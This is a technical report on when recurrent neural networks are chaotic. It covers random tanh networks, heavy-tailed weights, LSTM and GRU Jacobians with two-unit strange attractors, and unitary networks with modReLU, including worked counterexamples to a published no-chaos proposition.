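The same theory gives the exponent λ through an equation from quantum mechanics. If E_0 is the lowest energy of a particle in a well whose shape follows from c(τ), then λ = −1 + √(1 − E_0), which is positive exactly when E_0 is negative. Just above the threshold, λ is close to (g − 1)²/2, so it rises slowly at first as g increases. At g = 1.1, λ is about 0.005 per time constant, and a small gap takes about 139 time constants to double.

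This approximation soon becomes too high compared with values from Engelken and colleagues. For much larger g, the exponent grows only like the logarithm of g.

| Coupling strength g | λ per time constant | (g − 1)²/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.36 | 0.030 | 0.066 |
| 1.62 | 0.063 | 0.194 |
| 2.03 | 0.116 | 0.527 |

For the leak-free network there is a simpler formula, which Clark traces to work by Molgedey and others:

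λ = ½ ln(g²q),

where q is the average squared slope of the units. A short calculation shows where it comes from. One step first multiplies each component of a small gap by the slope of its unit, which reduces the squared length by a factor of about q. The random matrix then multiplies the squared length by about g². At g = 10 most units are saturated, and solving the mean-field equations gives a q of only about 0.055. But g² is 100, so the squared length still grows about 5.5 times per step, and λ is about 0.86.

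### When the threshold moves

The result at g = 1 depends on the network having infinitely many units, independent weights with zero mean and finite variance, no input, and an activation function shaped like tanh. The weights needn't be normally distributed. If they are uniform between −1/√N and 1/√N, for instance, g is 1/√3, or about 0.58, well below the threshold.

The transition to chaos is less sharp in finite networks. In one network of 1,000 units that Pazó simulated, the zero state lost stability at g = 1.006, but chaos appeared only at a somewhat larger g, with periodic motion in between. Near the threshold, two networks with weights drawn at the same g can behave differently, so g alone may not determine whether a particular network is chaotic.

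The shape of the activation function can change the transition more fundamentally. Pazó replaced tanh(x) with tanh(x) + ε tanh³(x), which has slope 1 at zero for any ε. For ε below 1/3, chaos sets in gradually, as with tanh. Above 1/3, the function is steeper slightly away from zero than at zero. Activity can then persist at a coupling too weak to start it from rest, and λ is clearly positive as soon as chaos appears.

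With ε = 1, the chaotic attractor exists when g is above about 0.866. The zero state is also stable until g reaches 1, so between these values the starting state determines whether the network becomes chaotic or goes to zero. In a network of 4,000 units at g = 0.92, Pazó took a state on the chaotic attractor and scaled down the activity of all units together. The network returned to chaos if more than about 23% of the variance remained, and went to the zero state if less remained.

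Random input also moves the threshold. *Dynamics of random recurrent neural networks* finds that with noise, a network can lose local stability before λ becomes positive. A later section covers the effect of input.

### How many directions are unstable

The largest exponent does not show whether a large network is chaotic in a few directions or in many. To find out, Engelken and colleagues (2023) computed the whole Lyapunov spectrum of the random tanh network for sizes from 200 to 10,000 units, with g = 10. When they plotted the exponents against rank divided by N, the curves for different sizes lay on top of one another.

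Physicists call this extensive chaos. If N doubles, the number of positive exponents, the dimension of the attractor and the entropy rate all roughly double, but λ hardly changes. A larger network has more independent unstable directions, but a small gap between two trajectories grows at about the same rate.

Extensive chaos is unsurprising in a fluid, because distant regions barely affect one another and a larger tank behaves like several small ones. A random network has no such regions, because every unit connects to every other. In some fully connected networks, chaos is not extensive.

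The attractor is still small compared with the state space. In continuous time, its dimension stays below 10% of N at every coupling strength that Engelken and colleagues tried. One reason is the leak. Because of it, and because no unit connects to itself, the exponents average exactly −1 per time constant at any coupling strength. The spectrum is nearly symmetric around that value, so most directions contract.

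Saturation is another reason, and it also explains the fall in the number of positive exponents at large g. The effect is easiest to see in a leak-free network with the "hard tanh", which passes numbers between −1 and 1 unchanged and cuts off everything outside. A saturated unit then has a slope of exactly zero and transmits nothing. If a fraction p of the units are unsaturated, Engelken and colleagues find that the exponents are

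λ_i = λ + ½ ln(1 − i/(pN)) for i below pN,

and minus infinity for the rest. It follows that the positive exponents make up a share p − 1/g² of the total. Solving the mean-field equations for p gives a share of about 20% at g = 2, where λ is 0.30. At g = 10, λ has risen to 1.05, but only about 7% of the exponents are positive.

For the tanh network itself, the full spectrum had no general theory until October 2026, when Clark derived it for infinitely large N. The 1988 paper had posed this as an open problem. Clark's method counts how many exponents lie below a chosen value s:

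1. Multiply every step Jacobian by the same factor, chosen to lower all exponents by s. Directions whose exponents were below s now shrink over time, and the others grow.
2. Give the linearised network a small push at one step, and look for the response that stays smallest over the whole past and future. The part of the push in shrinking directions has to continue forwards in time, and the part in growing directions backwards.
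3. Measure how strongly each unit responds, one step later, to a push on that same unit. The sum over all units equals the number of shrinking directions.
4. To calculate this sum for large N, add one unit to the network and require it to have the same statistics as all the others.

The predicted spectra agree closely with simulations of 4,096 units at g = 3 and g = 5, for time steps δ from 0.05 to 0.5. The theory also shows that the chaos is extensive and reproduces the eventual decline of the attractor's dimension as g increases. At δ = 0.5, the dimension peaks near g = 10. The derivation is not yet a proof, because it assumes that two limits can be taken in either order. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced the first version, working alone for 100 minutes. Clark then used that model and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to find the simpler version above.

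### Networks with a few very large weights

The threshold at g = 1 requires weights with a finite variance. There is growing evidence that connection strengths in the brain have heavy tails, meaning that a few are far larger than the rest. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (Xie, Mihalas and Kuśmierz, 2025) studies leak-free tanh networks with weights drawn from a family of distributions with a parameter α. The weights are normally distributed at α = 2, while a smaller α gives heavier tails and an infinite variance. The typical size of a weight is g/N^{1/α}.

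Earlier theory predicted that an infinitely large network of this kind is chaotic at any g above zero. Xie and colleagues show that finite networks still have a threshold. Their derivation assumes that the network draws new weights at every step. Near the zero state, each step then multiplies the typical size of the state by

g × ((1/N) Σ_j |z_j|^α)^{1/α},

where the z_j are random draws from the same distribution with its scale set to 1. The threshold is the g at which the logarithm of this factor averages zero.

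For normally distributed weights, the sum divided by N settles at a fixed value, and the threshold is the familiar one. With heavy tails, a larger network is more likely to contain an extreme weight, so the sum divided by N keeps growing with N. The threshold then falls roughly as 1/(ln N)^{1/α}. At α = 1, going from a thousand units to a million would about halve the threshold. In simulations with fixed weights, thresholds varied between draws, especially in small networks, but clustered around the prediction.

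Xie and colleagues then computed exponents for networks of 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 units. With heavier tails, λ rose more slowly as g passed the threshold, so the network stayed close to the edge of chaos over a wider range of weights. The attractor also had fewer dimensions. Each exponent is an average over only the last 100 of 3,000 steps, so its sign is unreliable near zero. The trend is therefore more certain than the exact values of g at which λ crosses zero.

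When α is below 1, λ stays near zero at intermediate g, and at larger g the network seems to settle into stable, non-chaotic behaviour. Scaling up all the weights can make such a network more stable.

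## Can LSTMs and GRUs be chaotic?

LSTMs and GRUs can both be chaotic. Their gates give the network a direct path for carrying its old state forward, and that path always shrinks small differences between states. But these networks also have the weight matrices that make a plain recurrent network chaotic, and those matrices can amplify a difference faster than the direct path shrinks it. The evidence for chaos in the smallest known examples, which have two units, is numerical. For large random networks, there is also a theory of how each gate shifts the onset of chaos.

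### The LSTM's step Jacobian

An LSTM keeps its long-term memory in the cell state c_t and passes a filtered version of it, the hidden state h_t, to the rest of the network. With zero input, one step is

```
f_t = σ(W_f h_{t−1} + b_f)         forget gate
i_t = σ(W_i h_{t−1} + b_i)         input gate
o_t = σ(W_o h_{t−1} + b_o)         output gate
n_t = tanh(W_n h_{t−1} + b_n)      new content
c_t = f_t c_{t−1} + i_t n_t
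h_t = o_t tanh(c_t)
```

Here σ is the logistic sigmoid, and vectors multiply component by component. External input would add one term to each of the first four brackets.

With zero input, every orbit of an LSTM is bounded. The components of h_t lie between −1 and 1, so the forget gates stay below some value f_max < 1. Each step keeps at most a fraction f_max of each component of the cell state and adds a term smaller than 1 in magnitude, so in the long run no component can exceed 1/(1 − f_max) in magnitude.

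The step Jacobian has four blocks because each half of the new state depends on both halves of the old one. *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs* (Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab, 2020) gives this Jacobian in the following form, where D(v) is the diagonal matrix with the vector v on its diagonal.

| Derivative of | with respect to c_{t−1} | with respect to h_{t−1} |
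|---|---|---|
| c_t | D(f_t) | G_t |
| h_t | D(m_t f_t) | D(m_t) G_t + D(o_t (1 − o_t) tanh(c_t)) W_o |

The vector m_t = o_t (1 − tanh²(c_t)) measures how strongly a change in the cell state shows up in the hidden state. The matrix G_t collects the ways in which the old hidden state affects the new cell state:

G_t = D(i_t (1 − n_t²)) W_n + D(n_t i_t (1 − i_t)) W_i + D(c_{t−1} f_t (1 − f_t)) W_f.

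The three terms are the effects through the new content, the input gate and the forget gate.

The top left block is the direct memory path. Over many steps, it multiplies a gap in each cell by the successive forget gates, which are all below 1. If a cell's forget gate stays at 0.9, about 0.5% of the gap is left after 50 steps. If all four weight matrices were zero, this would be the only path from one step to the next, and λ would be negative. Any lasting expansion therefore has to come through the loop from the hidden state to the gates and new content, and back.

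A weak enough loop can't produce chaos. Suppose the norm of G_t never exceeds K. Let a be the size of a small gap in the cell state and b the size of the gap in the hidden state. The blocks then give

new a ≤ f_max a + K b,

new b ≤ new a + (‖W_o‖/4) b.

Both gaps shrink to zero exponentially if ‖W_o‖ is below 4 and K is below (1 − f_max)(1 − ‖W_o‖/4). This bound was calculated for this report and, like the norm bound for plain networks, is far from tight. It shows that long memory makes chaos harder to rule out, because a cell that forgets slowly adds up what the loop returns over many steps. With f_max = 0.9 and ‖W_o‖ = 1, for example, K has to be below 0.075.

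The exponent has to be computed from all four blocks of the Jacobian. For example, if an LSTM with one unit, no biases and new-content weight w rests at zero, all its gates are 1/2. The full Jacobian then has eigenvalues 0 and 1/2 + w/4, while the block from hidden state to hidden state is only w/4. If w is 3, a gap would shrink to 75% at each step according to that block alone, but it actually grows by 25%. Because the state includes both hidden and cell values, an LSTM with N units has 2N exponents. *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* tracks only N, one for each unit, and notes that further state variables would add another N.

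### A necessary condition for chaos

Mikhaeil and colleagues prove a proposition about chaos in LSTMs. Suppose an LSTM has a chaotic attractor. Then for every starting state z_1 = (h_1, c_1) in its basin,

γ = lim_{T→∞} ‖∂z_T/∂z_1‖^{1/T} > 1,

where ∂z_T/∂z_1 is the block matrix of derivatives of the final hidden and cell states with respect to the starting ones. The published formula has a plain square root, but the root has to be a T-th root for γ to measure growth per step. With a square root, γ would be infinite whenever λ is positive.

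The proof has four steps:

1. Write each step Jacobian in its four blocks.
2. Multiply two successive Jacobians. By the chain rule, each block of the product is a derivative across two steps. For instance, the hidden state two steps later depends on the first hidden state partly through the hidden state in between and partly through the cell state in between.
3. Repeat the argument for all T steps. The product of all the step Jacobians is then ∂z_T/∂z_1, so λ is the limit of (1/T) ln ‖∂z_T/∂z_1‖.
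4. On a chaotic attractor λ is positive, so γ, which equals e^λ, is above 1. Oseledets' theorem then extends the result to the basin.

The last step really gives the result for almost every starting state, and only under the extra assumption about basins described earlier.

The proposition restates λ > 0 in terms of the LSTM's two kinds of state. It assumes a chaotic attractor, so it can't show that any LSTM has one. It also gives no condition on the weights, unlike the corollary for plain networks. Checking whether γ is above 1 requires running the LSTM and multiplying its Jacobians, which is the same work as computing λ.

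### A two-unit LSTM with a strange attractor

The best-known example comes from Laurent and von Brecht. They drew the weights of a two-unit LSTM from a normal distribution with standard deviation 5, rounded them to whole numbers and set all biases to zero:

```
W_f = | −2   6 |   W_i = | −1  −4 |   W_o = |  4   1 |   W_n = | −1  −6 |
      |  0  −6 |         | −3  −2 |         | −9  −7 |         |  6  −9 |
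```

They started the network from a random state with all four components between 0 and 1, discarded the first 1,000 steps, and plotted the two hidden components up to step 100,000. The points trace thin curves that look tangled, partly because the plot is a flat projection of a four-dimensional object. Enlarging one branch shows several finer strands, and enlarging one of those shows finer strands again. Such a fractal set is called a strange attractor. Most of the orbits that started in the same range ended up on this attractor.

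Laurent and von Brecht then tested sensitivity to small changes in the starting state. They made 100,000 copies of one starting state, changing each component by a random amount of at most 10^−7. After 200 steps, the copies were spread over essentially the whole attractor. In a second test, two orbits that started on the attractor 10^−7 apart stayed together at first and diverged strongly after about 50 steps. If the gap had grown to about 1 by then, its average growth rate was about 0.3 per step. This is a rough estimate, since they did not calculate λ.

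The network can't settle at zero. Near that state, the cell state is multiplied by approximately the matrix I/2 + W_n/4 at each step. The eigenvalues of this matrix are −0.75 ± 1.12i, with absolute value about 1.35, so small states spiral outwards. This calculation doesn't determine what happens further out, where the gates and tanh begin to saturate.

All of this is strong numerical evidence, but a finite run can't exclude a very long stable cycle, or a long irregular transient that eventually dies out. Rounding errors also mean that the computed orbit isn't an exact orbit of the network. A proof could use interval arithmetic, in which the computer replaces every number by a range guaranteed to contain the true value. There are two things one might try to prove with it:

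- **That chaotic orbits exist.** It would be enough to find a small four-dimensional block of states that some number of steps stretches right across itself at least twice, as in the horseshoe map. The block would then contain infinitely many chaotic orbits, but typical orbits might still end up somewhere else.
- **That the attractor is chaotic.** One would need a region that the update rule maps into itself, and a proof that small gaps grow exponentially along typical orbits inside it. The simplest way is to find a range of directions at every point that the Jacobians both preserve and stretch. Such a range may not exist here, because a smooth fold can turn a stretching direction into a shrinking one.

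### The GRU and its two-unit example

A GRU has no separate cell state. With zero input, it follows the rule

```
u_t = σ(W_u h_{t−1} + b_u)                  update gate
r_t = σ(W_r h_{t−1} + b_r)                  reset gate
n_t = tanh(W_n (r_t h_{t−1}) + b_n)         new content
h_t = u_t h_{t−1} + (1 − u_t) n_t
```

In this version, u_t is the fraction of the old state that the network keeps. Some papers, including Laurent and von Brecht's, use u_t for the fraction that the network replaces. Each new state is a weighted average of the old state and a number between −1 and 1, so orbits are bounded.

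The step Jacobian is

J_t = D(u_t) + D((1 − u_t)(1 − n_t²)) W_n [D(r_t) + D(h_{t−1} r_t (1 − r_t)) W_r] + D((h_{t−1} − n_t) u_t (1 − u_t)) W_u.

The first term is the memory path, and its entries are below 1, like those of the LSTM's forget gate. The second term is the effect of the old state on the new content, both directly and through the reset gate. The last term appears because a change in the old state also changes how much of that state the network keeps.

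There is a simple reason to expect chaos in GRUs, which is that they contain plain networks as a special case. If W_u and W_r are zero, both gates are constant. With no bias in the new content, and the same u and r for every unit, the rule becomes

h' = u h + (1 − u) tanh(r W_n h).

In terms of the variable x = r W_n h, this is

x' = u x + (1 − u) r W_n tanh(x),

which is the leaky network from the previous section, with time step δ = 1 − u and weight matrix J = r W_n. A large random network of that kind is chaotic when its coupling strength is above 1. If the gates have no biases either, r is 1/2, so W_n needs a coupling strength above 2.

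GRUs whose gates do respond to the state can also be chaotic, even with two units. Laurent and von Brecht give an example with no biases. With u_t as the fraction kept, its weights are

```
W_u = |  0  −1 |   W_r = | 0  1 |   W_n = | −5  −8 |
      | −1  −1 |         | 1  0 |         |  8   5 |
```

Its attractor also shows finer structure at each enlargement, and they report the same sensitivity to the starting state. The main alternative to chaos is quasi-periodic motion, because the network's zero state is an unstable spiral, and orbits that leave such a spiral often end up circulating on a closed curve. The fractal structure is evidence against quasi-periodic motion, but a computed λ would be more direct evidence.

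### Why a two-unit GRU can't be chaotic in continuous time

This example seems to conflict with an analysis by Jordan, Sokół and Park (2019), in *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems*. They note that one GRU step has the same form as one step of Euler's method, the simplest way of simulating a differential equation. The matching equation is

dh/dt = (1 − u)(−h + tanh(W_n (r h) + b_n)),

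where u and r depend on h as before. A GRU takes steps of length 1 along this equation.

For two units in continuous time, they found 36 arrangements of several fixed points, with up to 11 in one network. They also found stable cycles, and orbits that leave a fixed point and eventually return to it. In one family of networks, the new-content matrix rotates the state through a fixed angle and stretches it. As they reduced the angle from 60 degrees, a stable cycle replaced a stable fixed point at about 47 degrees.

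None of this is chaotic, and chaos is impossible with constant input. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a bounded orbit of a smooth flow in the plane approaches a fixed point, a cycle, or a set of fixed points joined by orbits. Orbits can't cross, so a curve that keeps winding around in a plane restricts where it can go next, leaving no room to stretch and fold. In three dimensions curves can pass over one another, so the theorem no longer applies.

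A discrete orbit jumps from point to point instead of tracing a curve, so it can land on the other side of its own earlier path. Two dimensions are therefore enough for chaos.

The zero state of Laurent and von Brecht's GRU is stable in continuous time but unstable in the GRU itself. In continuous time, its eigenvalues are −0.5 ± 1.56i, and the negative real part makes small states spiral inwards. The GRU moves in a straight line for a whole unit of time while the continuous path curves sharply, so it lands further from zero. Its eigenvalues are 1 larger, 0.5 ± 1.56i, so a small state grows by a factor of about 1.64 at each step. The zero state would be stable only with steps shorter than about 0.37 time units.

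Jordan and colleagues describe GRUs as approximating the continuous system. The approximation is reasonable when the state changes little from one step to the next, for example when the update gates are close to 1. With weights as large as 8 and gates near 1/2, it fails even at the simplest fixed point, so a continuous-time analysis can't show that a particular two-unit GRU is free of chaos.

### How the gates move the boundary of chaos

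For large random networks, the theory resembles the one for plain networks. Can and colleagues draw each weight matrix at random in the same way, but give each its own coupling strength. Below, g is the coupling strength of the new-content matrix W_n.

For a GRU with no bias in its new content, the zero state is stable when

σ(b_u) + (1 − σ(b_u)) σ(b_r) g < 1,

which simplifies to σ(b_r) g < 1. The update gate drops out. Keeping more of the old state slows both growth and decay, but doesn't change which of them happens. With no biases, the threshold is g = 2. Raising the reset gate's bias lowers it towards 1, the threshold for a plain network.

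The reset gate's own weights also matter because they make the gate respond to the state. When the network is at rest, every reset gate is 1/2 and the average of r² is 1/4, so activity can grow from rest only if g²/4 is above 1, which means g must be above 2. Once units are active, very strong reset-gate weights push about half of the gates to nearly 1 and the rest to nearly 0, which raises the average of r² to about 1/2. Activity might then sustain itself if g²/2 is above 1, which means g must be above √2, or about 1.41. For g between √2 and 2, the zero state is therefore stable, but other states may also be possible.

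In 2020, Can and colleagues placed the start of chaos in this range at the point where many unstable fixed points appear. In *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks*, Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab (2021) found that the two happen separately in a related continuous-time network, whose output gate plays much the same role as the GRU's reset gate. At first, the new fixed points have no lasting effect on the dynamics. Chaos appears only when the output gate responds more steeply, and only if g is above √(8/3), about 1.63. As g approaches 2, the fixed points appear at a steepness of about 2.83, and chaos at about 3.46.

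At this transition λ jumps from a negative value to a positive one, while the zero state remains stable. In a finite network the irregular motion eventually decays to zero, though this takes longer with more units. Such an orbit isn't chaotic by the working definition, but an exponent measured before the motion decays would be positive. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conjecture that GRUs have the same abrupt transition.

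Near the transition to chaos, constant random input can make a stable network chaotic. At g = 3, where the network is chaotic without input, the same kind of input stabilises it. A steeper output gate raises all the Lyapunov exponents and increases the dimension of the attractor.

The update gate mostly affects how fast the network's state changes. In the continuous-time network, a steeper gate brings more of the Lyapunov exponents close to zero, and in the limit the gate acts as a switch that leaves about half of the units frozen at any time. With a constant output gate, the network in this limit is marginally stable instead of chaotic for g between 2 and about 6.2. Small differences between states neither grow nor shrink along many directions, so the network can hold a memory for a long time. At any finite steepness, some instability remains and the memory is eventually lost.

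Many of this theory's results are only indirect evidence about chaos, because they concern the eigenvalues of a single Jacobian, which determine λ only at a fixed point. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also derived an equation for λ itself. Its solutions agree well with simulations of 2,000 units when the update gate is constant, but not when that gate is steep.

### What a higher forget-gate bias does

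In an LSTM, separate gates control how much old memory to keep and how much new content to add, so the forget gate does affect the threshold. Can and colleagues show that, with no bias in the new content, the zero state is stable when

σ(b_f) + σ(b_o) σ(b_i) g < 1.

The table gives the resulting thresholds when the output gate has no bias.

| Forget-gate bias | Input-gate bias | Forget gate at rest | g at which the zero state becomes unstable |
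|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0.05 | 3.81 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.73 | 2.00 |

Raising the forget-gate bias alone makes the zero state easier to destabilise. Lowering the input-gate bias by the same amount cancels the effect, because σ(−b) = 1 − σ(b). Laurent and von Brecht used the biases in the last row for their 228-unit LSTM trained on text, and its initial weights correspond to a g of about 0.6. Its zero state was therefore probably stable before training, which suggests that training caused the chaos it later showed with zero input.

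Instability at zero doesn't determine λ on the attractor, where a higher forget-gate bias may have a different effect. Cells with forget gates near 1 can accumulate large values, where tanh(c_t) is nearly flat, m_t is close to zero, and changes in the cell state hardly reach the hidden state. With such weak feedback through the hidden state, each cell would contribute an exponent of roughly ln f, where f is the value of its forget gate. This exponent is −0.69 for a forget gate of 0.5 but only −0.05 for one of 0.95, so raising the bias would push these exponents towards zero from below. Can and colleagues find a related effect in random LSTMs, where more eigenvalues of the step Jacobian gather near 1 when the forget gates respond more steeply to the hidden state.

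Only half of the spectrum would behave this way, because there are N cells and 2N exponents. The hidden state has little memory of its own. If W_o is zero, the current cell state completely determines the hidden state, and the other N exponents are minus infinity.

The test is also harder to interpret when the exponent is close to zero. For an LSTM with a high forget-gate bias, it may take a long run to tell whether λ is slightly positive or slightly negative.

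### Newer gated networks

The loop from the hidden state back to the gates is also the first thing to check in newer designs. The xLSTM, introduced in 2024 as a successor to the LSTM, has two kinds of layer. One kind, the sLSTM, still computes its gates and new content partly from the previous hidden state, so it could be chaotic. It also uses exponential gates and rescales its memory, so its Jacobian differs from the LSTM's and the thresholds above don't apply to it.

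The other kind, the mLSTM, computes its gates and new content only from the layer's current input. Two copies that receive the same input therefore have identical gates, and each step multiplies the gap between their memories by the forget gate. If that gate is a sigmoid that stays below 1 by a fixed margin, the gap shrinks to zero. Feeding the network's output back as its input removes this guarantee, because the two copies then no longer receive the same input.

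## Can a unitary or orthogonal network be chaotic?

A unitary network with no feedback from its output cannot be chaotic if all its biases are zero or negative. A published proof extends this to every unitary network, but it does not account for the effect of positive biases. With positive biases, bounded chaotic orbits exist, although there seems to be no published example of a unitary network with a chaotic attractor.

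### The unitary network and modReLU

Arjovsky, Shah and Bengio (2015), in *Unitary Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced the design to stop training signals from exploding or vanishing over long sequences. One step is

z_t = modReLU(W z_{t−1} + V s_t).

All eigenvalues of the unitary matrix W have absolute value 1. Ordinary training would soon make W non-unitary, so Arjovsky and colleagues built it as a product of simple unitary matrices, such as reflections and Fourier transforms. This product remains unitary whatever values the matrices' parameters take.

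The activation function modReLU acts on each complex number z separately. It adds a trainable bias b to the number's size |z| and keeps its angle:

modReLU(z) = (|z| + b) z/|z| if |z| + b ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

The number z = 3 + 4i has size 5. A bias of −1 reduces the size to 4 and gives 2.4 + 3.2i, while a bias of 2 raises it to 7 and gives 4.2 + 5.6i. A bias of −6 makes the output zero. Arjovsky and colleagues had first tried separate ReLUs on the real and imaginary parts, but these usually performed poorly. They suspected that this damaged the angle, which may carry information across many steps.

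Training started with all biases at zero, where modReLU changes nothing and the network is linear. As *Advantages of biologically-inspired adaptive neural activation in RNNs during learning* (2020) notes, all Lyapunov exponents of a linear network with a unitary matrix are zero. Any chaos would therefore have to come from the biases that training produces.

### The published proof

Mikhaeil and colleagues state as a proposition that a unitary network "cannot have any chaotic orbit". Their proof uses the same kind of norm bound as for plain networks. Each step Jacobian combines W with a matrix D_t of derivatives of the activation function. W preserves length, so its norm is 1 and drops out:

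‖J_T J_{T−1} ··· J_2‖ ≤ ‖D_T‖ ‖D_{T−1}‖ ··· ‖D_2‖.

The proof then sets every ‖D_t‖ to 1. The norm of the product of Jacobians therefore never exceeds 1, so its logarithm is never positive and λ is at most 0. As with plain networks, the argument would hold with or without input.

The argument depends on the claim about D_t. In *Convolutional unitary or orthogonal recurrent neural networks*, Magnasco (2023) also separates the matrix from the activation function, and points out that an activation whose slope stays between 0 and 1 can only contract. Arjovsky and colleagues had proved a similar bound on training signals for ReLU, whose slope is 0 or 1. They warned that the bound is "useless" if the slope can exceed 1, but their own network uses modReLU, whose derivative exceeds 1 when the bias is positive.

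### How modReLU stretches the plane

A complex number is a point in a plane, so modReLU can stretch a small gap by different amounts in different directions. Two points on the same ray from zero both move outwards by b, and the gap between them stays the same. Two points at the same distance from zero, separated by a small angle α, start about |z|α apart and end up (|z| + b)α apart. The stretching factor in this sideways direction is therefore

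1 + b/|z|.

| Bias | Stretching along the ray | Sideways stretching | Norm of the derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, unit off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative, unit on | 1 | Between 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Zero | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive | 1 | Above 1, without limit near zero | 1 + b/\|z\| |

With a bias of 0.5, for example, a number of size 0.1 has a sideways factor of 6.

*Complex Unitary Recurrent Neural Networks using Scaled Cayley Transform* (Maduranga, Helfrich and Ye, 2018) calculates derivatives that give the same result. It treats z and its complex conjugate as separate variables. For a positive bias b, the derivatives with respect to these variables have sizes 1 + b/(2|z|) and b/(2|z|). The largest stretch in any direction is the sum of these sizes, again 1 + b/|z|. Both sizes go to infinity as z approaches zero.

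The proof is sound when no bias is positive, and a stronger result also holds. In that case modReLU is continuous and never moves two points further apart, so two copies of the network that receive the same input can't separate, even slowly. With zero input, λ is exactly 0 unless the state shrinks to zero. This is because rotating every component of the starting state by the same angle rotates the whole orbit by that angle, so the gap between the original and rotated orbits neither grows nor shrinks exponentially.

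Maduranga and colleagues report that training typically makes some biases positive, even when they all start at zero. Forcing the biases to stay at or below zero removed the infinite derivatives but tended to hurt performance. Unitary networks as people normally train them don't meet this constraint, so the guarantee against chaos doesn't apply to them.

The large derivatives also cause trouble in training. Maduranga and colleagues fed images of handwritten digits to a network one pixel at a time, starting from a zero state and small random biases. The first pixels are usually blank, so the inputs to modReLU were much smaller than the biases, and the gradients overflowed before the end of the first pass through the data. Common implementations smooth modReLU to avoid division by zero, but this only partly limits the problem. With the usual smoothing constant of 10^−5 and a bias of 0.5, the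 derivative at zero is still about 159.

### An orbit with a positive exponent

A network with two units is enough to break the inequality λ ≤ 0. The following example is worked out here, not taken from a published source. The network has zero input and

```
W = | 0.8  −0.6 |      b = |  2 |
    | 0.6   0.8 |          | −1 |
```

W is a rotation, so it is unitary. It maps the state (2.5, 2.5) to (0.5, 3.5), and the biases then change it back to (2.5, 2.5). The state is therefore a fixed point.

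Because both numbers entering modReLU are positive and real, "along the ray" means the real direction and "sideways" means the imaginary direction. Real perturbations only rotate, since both factors are 1. For imaginary perturbations the factors are 1 + 2/0.5 = 5 and 1 − 1/3.5 = 5/7. Multiplying the rows of W by these factors gives

```
|  4    −3  |
| 3/7   4/7 |
```

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 1 and 25/7. The first corresponds to rotating both units by the same angle, which the network preserves. The second multiplies a gap by about 3.6 at each step, so λ = ln(25/7), or about 1.27.

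The proof's inequality is therefore false, but this doesn't show that the network is chaotic, because the orbit stays at one point and the working definition excludes unstable fixed points. Nearby orbits don't look chaotic either. If we add 0.7i to the first component and 0.1i to the second, the length of the state vector grows from 3.6 to 5.9 in four steps.

This kind of growth is a general obstacle to chaos with zero input. Multiplying by W preserves the length of the state, while a positive bias increases the magnitude of its unit. If some biases are positive and none are negative, the squared length of the state rises by at least the sum of the squared biases at every step, so every orbit goes to infinity. A bounded chaotic orbit with zero input therefore needs both positive and negative biases.

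### A bounded chaotic orbit

Such orbits exist, and you can prove this with a pocket calculator. The example below, also calculated for this report, uses a small constant input because that makes it easiest to follow. The published proposition allows such an input.

Take two units with biases 0.95 and −1. Let the top left entry of W be −0.001e^{i60°}, a very small number, and choose the other entries to make W unitary. The first unit receives a constant input of 0.001 and the second receives none. If the second unit starts at zero, the number entering it always has size below 1, so its bias switches it off at every step. Only the first unit, z, then matters. The number entering its activation function is

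0.001(1 − e^{i60°}z).

modReLU keeps the angle of this number and raises its size to just over 0.95. After the first step, the size of z always lies between 0.95 and 0.952, so the orbit is bounded.

The sensitivity comes from the subtraction. Let x be the angle of e^{i60°}z. When x is near zero, the network subtracts two nearly equal numbers. What remains is tiny, and a slight change in x alters its angle a great deal. modReLU then restores the normal size but keeps the new angle. If r is the size of z, the angle follows the rule

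x' = 60° − arctan(r sin x / (1 − r cos x)).

M is the range from −1° to 6.5°, and R is the range from 50° to 70°. The ends of these ranges move as follows when r is 0.95.

| x | Next x |
|---|---|
| −1° (lower end of M) | 78.3° |
| 6.5° (upper end of M) | −2.4° |
| 50° (lower end of R) | −1.9° |
| 70° (upper end of R) | 7.1° |

One step therefore maps M across all of M and R, and maps R across all of M. Raising r to 0.952 moves these values by less than a degree, and both facts still hold.

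An orbit can now visit M and R in any order in which R never comes twice in a row. We can choose the order by tossing a coin after each visit to M to decide where the orbit goes next. To find an orbit that follows this order, we begin with an arc of starting states that covers M. After one step, one piece of the arc covers M and another covers R. We keep the piece that matches the toss and continue in the same way. The pieces of the original arc that we keep are nested, and a starting state in all of them follows the whole sequence. This orbit never settles into a pattern because the coin tosses don't.

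Even allowing for the small changes in r, each step from M multiplies a small gap in x by at least 2.6, and each step from R multiplies it by at least 0.42. Every visit to R follows a visit to M, so even if the two alternate, the gap grows by a factor of at least 1.09 every two steps. The exponent λ is therefore above 0.04. The orbit is bounded, never settles and has a positive exponent, so it is chaotic, and the proposition is false as stated.

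The network can have chaotic orbits even with zero input. A unit with a bias of 0.5 and a weight of 0.5 to itself can stay at 1 forever, and can replace the constant input by supplying the same 0.001 through a small weight. Any matrix with a norm of at most 1 is a corner block of some unitary matrix twice its size, so four units are enough, with two of them permanently off.

These chaotic orbits are exceptional, however. When started from z = 0, the two-unit network settles into a cycle of three states, with x near −8°, 126° and 34°. A slight push off one of the chaotic orbits could send it to the same cycle. It appears to be an open question whether a unitary network with positive biases can have a chaotic attractor, so that typical nearby orbits remain irregular. Rules that fold an interval, as this one does, often have chaotic attractors at some parameter values, so such a network may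 well have one too.

### Real orthogonal networks

An orthogonal matrix is a unitary matrix whose entries are all real. Many networks in this family also use real states. Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio (2019), in *Cheap Orthogonal Constraints in Neural Networks*, used only real numbers because they saw no improvement from complex ones.

An orthogonal matrix has norm 1, so the norm bound for plain networks excludes chaos with tanh or ordinary ReLU. Magnasco suggests a ReLU with a slope of 1 + 1/τ, with τ large, to offset the contraction. This raises the limit on λ from 0 to ln(1 + 1/τ), or about 0.01 for τ = 100. The bound then no longer excludes chaos, but for that τ any gap would take at least about 100 steps to grow by a factor of 2.7.

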